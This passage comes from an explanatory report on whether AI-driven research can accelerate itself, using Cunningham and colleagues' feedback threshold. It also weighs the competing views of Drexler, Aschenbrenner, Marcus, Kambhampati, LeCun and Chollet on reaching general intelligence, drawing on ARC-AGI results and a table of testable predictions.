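The systems in this section are exposed to this problem to different degrees. A PRO-LONG agent checks its simulator against boards produced by the game, so a wrong rule soon shows up as a wrong prediction. AlphaEvolve's evaluators can measure running time precisely, but they must also check that the faster program still gives the right answers. Harness² has the weakest evidence because a language model judges whether a change helped. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation and biases shared between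 models make these comparisons less reliable. Their final scores, however, come from the benchmarks' own grading, so the average gains do not depend only on the editor's opinion.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

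return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, because the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

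Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by no more than about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had not been clearly shown to make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point leads to roughly 0.6 of a further point, so the gains shrink with each round, as in the shrinking series above. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

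Below the threshold, ability in their model still rises, but at a declining rate. In reality, companies also keep adding researchers and chips. AI revenue can pay for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop that this estimate leaves out.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment and probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have been worth more than earlier ones.

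Company figures show increases, but they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the productivity gain its staff reported, so much of the extra code may not have brought extra progress. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is a closer measure of research quality, but it covers single decisions, not whole projects.

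OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The figure also measures research inputs rather than results. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the loop is weaker. The success rates of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' own tasks, discussed in the previous section, are better evidence because they measure completed work.

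Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps with some parts of model development more than others, and the parts it helps least then limit overall progress. A kernel that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed. New ideas also need testing, and by one estimate experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If agents produce ideas faster than the chips can test them, more ideas add little. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches such a limit.

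A self-sustaining loop could also be confined to tasks that a program can check, such as optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A narrow system might still discover a more general method, such as a way for models to learn quickly from few examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the loop directly with a randomised trial of how much more research people complete when they have a more capable model.

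## Why do some researchers expect general intelligence from this route, and why do others doubt it?

Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that automated AI development could make a collection of narrow programs generally capable as a whole. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects tools and memory to let language models use abilities they already have. Gary Marcus and Subbarao Kambhampati think that a language model can't be reliable without other kinds of software. Yann LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong starting point, and François Chollet wants systems that write a new program for each new problem.

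### General systems from narrow parts

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out his argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A collection of AI services can cover a wide range of tasks even if each service, such as translation or circuit design, covers only one.
2. Building a new service consists of technical tasks, such as collecting data, training a model and testing it, and AI services can take these over one by one.
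3. A collection that includes the service of developing new services can therefore extend itself to any task that AI can learn, although no single part of it is generally intelligent.

Drexler separates the ability to learn from competence at a task. A person has both, but in AI the learning can take place during development, and the finished product need not learn. On this view, the fixed weights of a language model are not a major obstacle, because the organisation around the model can keep producing new versions and new tools.

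He wrote before ChatGPT and pictured many specialised programs. Since then, single language models have replaced separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, so breadth within one component has proved easier to achieve than he pictured. The third step is the most doubtful, because somebody has to notice that a service is missing and specify what it should do. The agents that spent six days on unpublished research questions could write code and run experiments, but they were poor judges of which experiments deserved more work. A system with that weakness could build the services it is asked for and still fail to identify which ones are missing.

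### Ability that the model already has

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts more weight on the language model itself. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that training gives a model much ability that it cannot use in a plain chat window. A person who had to answer a hard mathematics question with the first thing that came to mind would also do badly. Tools, memory, longer reasoning and computer use remove such handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling". He also expected computing power and algorithms each to contribute roughly a threefold improvement every year. He thought these trends together made it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

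As part of his evidence, Aschenbrenner cited METR results in which GPT-4 scored 5% on a set of tasks before any training as an assistant, 20% in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and a harness. He also compared tokens with thinking time. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a model that can make use of only a few hundred tokens has the equivalent of a few minutes for each problem, while one that can make use of a million has about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

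Some later results fit well with the view that tools release ability a model already has. Changing two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the same weights. But METR's figures combine the effects of tools and further training, and training changes the weights, so it may add ability as well as release it. A shortage of resources also does not explain why the research agents failed.

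Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and he does not claim that tools are enough.

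### Marcus and the case for hybrids

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2001 that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Neural networks learn patterns from examples and handle messy input such as speech well, but he holds that they do not reliably apply a rule to cases unlike their examples. A symbolic program applies its rule to any input of the right form but cannot handle messy input. He therefore argues that trustworthy general intelligence requires this combination, known as neurosymbolic AI.

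Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts both OpenAI's Code Interpreter and Anthropic's Claude Code as neurosymbolic. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code contains a 3,167-line block of conventional code with 486 branch points, and he concludes that such code, rather than a larger model, made the product better. The leak doesn't show how much that code contributes. In the SWE-Bench Pro comparison, the strongest models did about as well with little more than a command line as with a richer set of coding tools. This suggests that much of Claude Code's conventional code is dispensable, although the command line also ran exact code.

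A study that Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* supports his case better, because it directly compares hybrid and purely neural systems. Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz at Tufts University used the Tower of Hanoi to test models that control robots. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version in 95% of attempts, while the best purely neural model solved it in 34%. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural models in none. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus points out that the hybrid's designers built it for this purpose, whereas a general system would have to work out for itself what kind of planner a problem needs.

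He has never described Claude Code as AGI. In a post reproduced on traeai, a site that collects posts about AI, he counts 53 symbolic tools in Claude Code but still writes "not AGI". He thinks it makes too many mistakes to be trusted. Combining the two kinds of AI is also only the first of four steps he proposed in 2020, and the other three concern knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

### Does a Python interpreter count as symbolic AI?

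Many programmers think that Marcus has stretched the term "neurosymbolic". All software contains if-then rules, so by his standard ChatGPT has always been neurosymbolic. Some also accuse him of retreating. They say he used to call language models the wrong approach and now claims only that they work better with a Python interpreter, which AI companies have been giving them for years.

Marcus replies that he always held the more modest view. According to traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning*, he wrote in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplements, and he regards today's coding tools as examples of deep learning with such supplements. In another post on traeai, he denies seeing the companies' use of harnesses and symbolic tools as a failure, because he had recommended it for 30 years.

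A Python interpreter manipulates symbols by explicit rules, so it is literally correct to call a language model that uses one neurosymbolic. The password check is a poor comparison because it doesn't help answer the user's question. Scientific American describes a recognised kind of hybrid, the Program-Aided Language model, in which a language model turns a question into Python, the code computes the solution, and the model puts the result back into words. Ordinary use of a code interpreter is very close to this. But such a wide definition makes the theory hard to test, because if any model with a computer is neurosymbolic, the claim that AGI will be neurosymbolic rules out very little.

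Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland, who advocates hybrid systems, told Scientific American that simply joining a symbolic engine to a neural network is pointless. He wants a "conductor" that monitors the system's own thinking and decides how to combine the two parts, and he would regard a conductor that worked in every field as AGI. A language model with tools already decides when to call them, so on Colelough's view progress depends on how well it makes that decision. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, considers the whole argument a distraction and uses whatever works.

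Successes without tools challenge Marcus's view more than the dispute over words does. OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad without running code. GPT-6 Astra had no code interpreter in either of the two main harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, yet it described the games in a precise notation of its own. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls this vindicating because Astra built and used symbolic models of the games. But if the notation came from the language model, it could equally be evidence that a neural network can learn to handle symbols without a separate symbolic program. Little is known about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so either reading is possible. He thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended work.

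### Models that propose and checkers that decide

Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He and his colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model cannot guarantee a correct plan or reliably check its own, but that it is a good source of ideas. In their design, LLM-Modulo, outside programs make the final decision:

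1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Some check facts, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and others judge matters of style.
3. A controller combines the complaints into a new prompt.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the cycle repeats until the critics accept one or the budget runs out.

GPT-4 alone produced correct plans for an average of only about 12% of problems across several planning domains. With up to 15 rounds of criticism, it solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. When the researchers replaced the familiar words in the block problems but kept the same logic, it solved only about 10%.

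A simple formula shows why one checker could have such different effects. If the model has probability p of proposing a correct plan in each round, and the rounds are independent, then

P(success within k rounds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 12% chance of proposing a correct plan in each round, and the rounds are independent, it has about an 85% chance of proposing at least one in 15 rounds. If the chance per round is 1%, the total falls to 14%, and if it is zero, more rounds don't help. Real rounds are not independent, because criticism changes later proposals. Still, a sound checker can only reject wrong plans and cannot supply the idea for a correct one.

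Newer models need the checker less on short problems. Later in 2024, Kambhampati's group found that o1-preview, without a checker, solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of block problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, Marcus's 2025 essay in Communications of the ACM, cites further work by Kambhampati in which the written reasoning looked correct but the final answer was sometimes wrong. These models are now old, so the percentages are not current. The argument about guarantees does not depend on them, because a user who needs certainty has to check the plan however accurate the model is. Many valuable tasks, such as choosing a research question, have no sound checker.

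### LeCun and the missing world model

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that hybrids repair the wrong thing. Scientific American quotes him as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops an alternative, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. Drawn together from his recent talks, his argument has this form:

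1. An intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, which requires a model of how the world works.
2. Language models learn to predict text. This suits predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most of what happens in the real world is far less predictable.
3. Language models therefore do not acquire a reliable model of the world, and they are not a path to human-like intelligence.

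In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (October 2026), LeCun cited robots and cars as evidence. He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. He has also compared what a child sees with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in perhaps 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes. The training text is roughly the same size, and no person could read it in a lifetime. The comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and successive moments of vision are highly repetitive.

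LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a report on a lecture he gave in Paris in September, explains that JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings, whereas a language model learns to continue a sequence of words. One network, the encoder E, turns an observation x into a short description. A second, the predictor P, takes that description and an action a and predicts the description of the next observation, y. Training reduces

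error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

The system can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The training method has to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same description, which would reduce the prediction error to zero without teaching the encoder anything. A robot with a working predictor can compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. In 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not trained in. This is impressive for so little robot data, but far from what a ten-year-old can do.

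The lack of capable robots could have causes other than the limits of language models, because robots also need good hands, cheap hardware and training data that hardly exists. Astra has since controlled robot arms well enough to stand bottles upright, though slowly. It has also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and used them to plan. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether AI can build causal models of its surroundings without instructions, and says that Astra "clears this bar". The games have fixed rules and no randomness, so they do not test whether a model can handle the unpredictable world LeCun has in mind. Still, Astra's results make it hard to argue that a language model cannot form any kind of world model.

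*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* questions the standard Marcus applied when he used GPT's absurd mistakes as evidence that it had no world model. The essay argues that people don't have a perfect world model either, only untidy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, a system should be judged by how often its predictions fail, and a robot that has to act safely needs a much lower failure rate than a chatbot.

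### Chollet and programs written on demand

François Chollet objects that a larger store of existing skills does not bring a system closer to intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the success of ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skills and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributes some apparent progress to human annotators who fix individual weaknesses.

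The same post cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scientific American presents the survey as a rejection of neural networks on their own. But the "current approaches" of early 2025 already included models that searched the web and ran code, so it is unclear what the respondents thought of tools. The survey also predates the 2026 results.

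Chollet favours combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Suppose the solution to a puzzle is a sequence of eight operations, with 20 to choose from at each step. A blind search may have to try all 20^8, or 25.6 billion, sequences. If a neural network can narrow each step to the three most promising operations, only 3^8, or 6,561, sequences are left. The network supplies something like intuition, and the system checks its guesses by running the programs on the examples.

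A small experiment suggests what program search and neural networks each contribute. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, a neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, a report by Chollet and co-authors. The two contest scores may not come from the same puzzles, so the 7.5-point gap is only suggestive. GPT-6 reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, but with vastly more computing power.

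When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out and the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that a rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. The improvement came within about six months, in 2026. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, accepted it as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to need much more exploration than people even in games that AI eventually solved. It found that the leading models generally play as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules.

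ARC Prize did not accept that Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, offers some support for Chollet's caution. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same tests. If high scores on ARC-AGI-2 reflected a general ability to handle novelty, these models should have done better on the new games in ARC-AGI-3. But part of the gap for GPT-5.6 came from the harness. By mid-November, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3.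 These scores could reflect a general gain, practice on similar games or better harnesses, and the table does not list the harness used for each score.

Chollet and Marcus agree more than their different vocabularies suggest. In announcing its October 2026 research summit, ARC Prize described leading systems as "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize still thought AGI required new ideas. Chollet would presumably be less impressed that a system has an interpreter than that it can use one to write a good program for a problem nobody prepared it for.

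### Does borrowed ability count?

Nobody thinks an engineer unintelligent for using a calculator. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, goes further and argues that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. According to its parity principle, an outside process is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened in the head. For example, Tetris players can rotate a falling block in their imagination, which takes about a second, or on the screen with a button, which takes about a third of a second including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call only the mental rotation cognition.

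In Clark and Chalmers's better-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook, while Inga remembers it. They hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. A note file that the harness always loads meets these conditions fairly well, although Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a capability contortion. The web mostly does not meet them, because a careful reader should not trust a page automatically. A code interpreter is like the button that rotates shapes in Tetris, since it does work the model would otherwise have to do itself.

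Critics, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that a close connection between a mind and an object does not make the object part of the mind. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil doesn't do any of the mathematics. A code interpreter is a harder case because it does carry out the calculation.

ARC Prize's view is that a future AGI should succeed through the minimal interface of the Standard harness. Fairness is a good argument for this view, because the roughly 500 people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter either. If tools are part of the mind, a model with Python should be compared with a person with Python, and nobody has measured how well people with Python play these games.

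The parity principle concerns only where a mind ends, not how general it is. If Otto's notebook contained the answers to a physics exam, he would pass without being able to solve a new problem. Chollet's definition handles this case better because it discounts skill that a system had before the test. Developers can put ready-made skill into a model's weights as easily as into its harness, but a solver that the model writes while it plays is new. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system can acquire human skills, which does not exclude using an interpreter. Its minimal interface is therefore stricter than its definition, and is easier to justify as a way of comparing models than as a condition for general intelligence.

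### Where the predictions differ

All six positions are compatible with tools raising scores, so another high score with tools would not show which is right. The table gives an observation that would count against each position. These predictions follow from the arguments above, but not everyone who holds the positions has stated them in this form.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
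|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Systems of specialised services, including AI development, can extend to any task without one general agent | Such systems stall on unfamiliar tasks until a single, more general model takes over |
| Aschenbrenner | Tools, memory and time let models do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027 | At the end of 2027, well-equipped agents still depend on people to choose and redirect their research |
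| Marcus | Neural networks stay unreliable outside familiar cases unless they have symbolic components | A network known to have no symbolic component or tool stays reliable on unfamiliar problems of growing length |
| Kambhampati | Without an outside checker, plans become less reliable as problems get longer or more unfamiliar | An unaided model does as well on long, disguised problems as on short, familiar ones |
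| LeCun | Systems based on language models stay far behind people in the physical world, and world models overtake them | A robot run by a language model learns new household jobs as quickly as a person |
| Chollet | Models do badly on each new kind of task until developers have trained for it | A model matches people on a new kind of test built after its training, without a harness made for that test |

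The next new kind of benchmark from ARC Prize could provide a clear test of Chollet's prediction. The informative scores will come from models that already exist when the benchmark is published, because later models may have been trained on its format. Testing Aschenbrenner's prediction requires measuring the quality of whole research projects, because a rise in the amount of code that agents write would not be enough to support it.

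At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, translating published proofs into a form that a program can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. On the day Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, since he helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and now points to a list that partly describes superintelligence. The criticism is fair for the Nobel-level discoveries, which very few people could make, but weaker for the proofs, which trained people can translate and current systems come close to translating.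 The judges of the bet would still have to decide whether a valid proof that takes a different route from the published one, like the one Astra wrote for Bastounis and colleagues, counts as a translation.
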